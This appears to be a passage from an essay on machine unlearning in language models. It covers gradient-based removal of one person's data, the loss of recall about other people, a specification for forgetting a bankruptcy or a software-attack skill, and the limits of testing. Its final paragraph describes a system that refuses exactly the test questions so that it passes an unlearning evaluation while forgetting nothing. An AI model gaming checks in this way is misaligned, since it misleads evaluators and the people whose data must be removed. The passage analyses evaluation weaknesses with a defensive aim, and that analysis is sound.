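The developer saves ∇L(D) at the end of training. When Ilse's letter arrives, the developer deletes her documents and computes ∇L(R) from the remaining data. The difference between the two gradients gives the effect of the deleted documents. The developer then moves the parameters one step in the direction that makes the model worse at predicting those documents, resets the parameters most closely tied to them, and trains briefly on the retain set. On Llama-2-7B, this took less than eight minutes per removal, changed less than 7% of the parameters and used less than 0.025% of the retain set.

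"We cannot unlearn from nothing", Newatia and colleagues write, and RELOAD uses the saved gradient in place of the deleted documents. They argue that reconstructing a person's data from the gradient would be difficult in practice, but do not claim that it is impossible. RELOAD shortens the time for which the developer holds information about Ilse, but the developer still has to work out who she is and find her documents in order to delete them.

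### Shared names and shared facts

That is harder because a dentist in Tromsø is also called Ilse Maren. CNIL suggests that developers say in advance what extra information they need when people share a name. MAGE's repeated questions would not separate the two women, because a model that confuses them may mention dentistry in all ten answers. A short description would help only if the model can tell them apart.

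Even when only one person has a given name, facts about that person can also be about others. For example, the fact that Jonas Maren has one sister, Ilse, is in both K(Ilse) and K(Jonas). Under Han and colleagues' definition, a developer who removes K(Ilse) also removes this fact from what the model knows about Jonas. The definition excludes everything in K(Ilse) from the material to be kept, so a test of what the model has kept would not detect the loss, and no one would notice it until Jonas complained.

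An experiment by Han and colleagues shows how far such losses can spread. They made one model forget five people in turn and measured its recall about all five after each step. Removing Bruce Lee lowered recall about Jackie Chan from 0.79 to 0.57, before they had tried to remove Chan. This is not surprising, since both men starred in martial arts films. Removing Chan then lowered recall about the next person, listed only as Warren, from 0.76 to 0.26, while recall about the last person, Christina, fell only from 0.70 to 0.66. Han and colleagues report that the earlier removals lasted, but they don't discuss these losses. With five people the pattern could be an accident, but it suggests that a developer can't predict which other people a model will lose recall about just by looking for shared facts.

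Ordinary questions also mix what a system should forget with what it should keep. "What do Jonas Maren's brothers and sisters do for a living?" is about both siblings. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) cites an argument that benchmarks overstate progress by testing the two kinds of information separately. Before testers can use a mixed question, someone has to decide on the right answer. The system could say that Jonas has a sister who tunes pianos, say only that he has a sister, or refuse. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) requires a target to specify both the scope of the unlearning and the response the model should give afterwards.

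### A complete specification

Each of these definitions covers part of what a developer needs to know. The specification below combines them with Quine's two readings, Elga and Rayo's access tables and the distinction between storing a fact and deriving it. The full specification is not proposed in any of these sources. The table fills in its eight entries for Ilse and for a dangerous skill, attacking software, in a model that anyone can download.

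| What to settle | Ilse Maren | Attacking software |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what, and how to pick it out | The tuner in Bergen who owns Nordtone and is Jonas Maren's sister, not the dentist in Tromsø | Turning a flaw in a program into a working attack that takes control of it |
| Which information | The 2009 bankruptcy and the details in the notice | The ability to build the attack, and instructions good enough for a user to build it |
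| Which routes | Her name in any spelling, "Nordtone", her face, her brother, and descriptions of her, in Norwegian and English | Direct requests, requests that look like debugging, pasted source code, and use of tools |
| Whose questions, and what they already know | Customers and lenders who know her name, business or family but have not seen the notice | A programmer without security training who has the source code, a hint about the flaw and time for 100 attempts |
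| Which parts of the system | The whole chatbot, including parameters, saved memories, search and filters | The parameters alone, because users can remove everything else |
| Whether derivable information counts | Yes, if the system supplies a premise that the user lacked | Yes, however the model arrives at the attack |
| What the system must keep, and what it should answer | Her trade and address, the dentist's records, and the fact that Jonas has a sister; it should answer normally and leave out the bankruptcy | Ordinary programming, and finding and repairing flaws; it should offer a repair |
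| What evidence would show success | No listed user learns more than an agreed amount by any listed route, at all three levels of test | A low success rate on new practice programs, even after testers have trained the model further |

Part of this fits in a formula. Let I be the information to remove, S the routes and B the kinds of user, each with some prior knowledge. Write p(i | b) for the chance that a user of kind b gets i right without the system, and p(i | b, r) for the chance after using route r. The target is then

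p(i | b, r) − p(i | b) ≤ ε for every i in I, r in S and b in B,

where ε is a small number that the parties agree on. The word "every" rules out averaging over routes. Subtracting p(i | b) means that the system is not to blame when a user pastes in the insolvency notice and asks what it says.

This is the disclosure view of forgetting. For the influence view, the developer would replace p(i | b) with p₀(i | b, r), the user's chance after asking a system that never had the data. Anything that system could derive would then no longer count against the developer, so the same chatbot can fail the first version and pass the second.

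Filling in the table requires making some choices explicit. Ilse has chosen to remove her bankruptcy but keep her family tie, so Jonas's biography loses only a remark about his sister's finances. A woman hiding from a former partner would enter her address, and would list a user who already knows her trade, her town and her relatives. In the other column, two entries conflict, because a model that can find and repair a flaw already has much of the knowledge an attacker needs. There may be no model that meets both, and it is better for a developer to discover this while filling in the table than after a training run.

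The completed form also summarizes what Ilse wants forgotten, so the developer should store it apart from the system and delete the identifying parts once they are no longer needed for tests.

### What another route costs

Each new route multiplies the work of testing. Ilse's entry has one fact, five routes, two languages and two kinds of user. If the tester tries the chatbot with its search tool on and off, and asks everything 20 times because the answers vary, that makes

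1 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 20 = 800 questions.

Adding Swedish, Danish and German raises the total to 2,000, and this is for one fact about one person.

Closing routes also deprives other people of useful answers. Let C(r) be the set of useful answers lost when the developer closes route r. The total loss from closing a set of routes S is the size of the union of C(r) over all r in S. Closing the route by name may affect the dentist, closing the one through Jonas affects people who ask about him, and closing "Bergen tradespeople who went bankrupt in 2009" affects a historian of the financial crisis. A more precise method can make each C(r) smaller, but with any given method, closing another route can only increase the total loss or leave it the same.

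Han and colleagues found that using more facts about a person, from 20 up to 100, generally made a model forget more but often damaged what it knew about related subjects. In another of their tests, which used facts written by ChatGPT, going from 50 to 70 facts reduced recall about the target on fill-in-the-blank questions from 16.1% to 13.5% and raised recall about related subjects from 66.9% to 72.7%. Well-chosen material can evidently make the removal more precise as well as more thorough.

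However much a developer spends, testing can't establish that a system has forgotten something by every route. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the questions people might ask would reveal the bankruptcy. A tester who draws 2,000 questions at random will miss all of the revealing ones with a probability of

(1 − 1/10,000)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82.

A lender with a reason to dig does not ask at random, and may find such a question sooner than the tester.

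A larger sample would improve these odds, but for any finite list of test questions, a developer could build a system that refuses exactly those questions and answers all others from unchanged parameters. That system would pass the test without having forgotten anything. Lizzo and Heck accept that this kind of evaluation cannot certify deletion. Testers can make such cheating harder by keeping their questions secret until the developer has finished and by writing new ones for each version of the system, but the list will still be finite.
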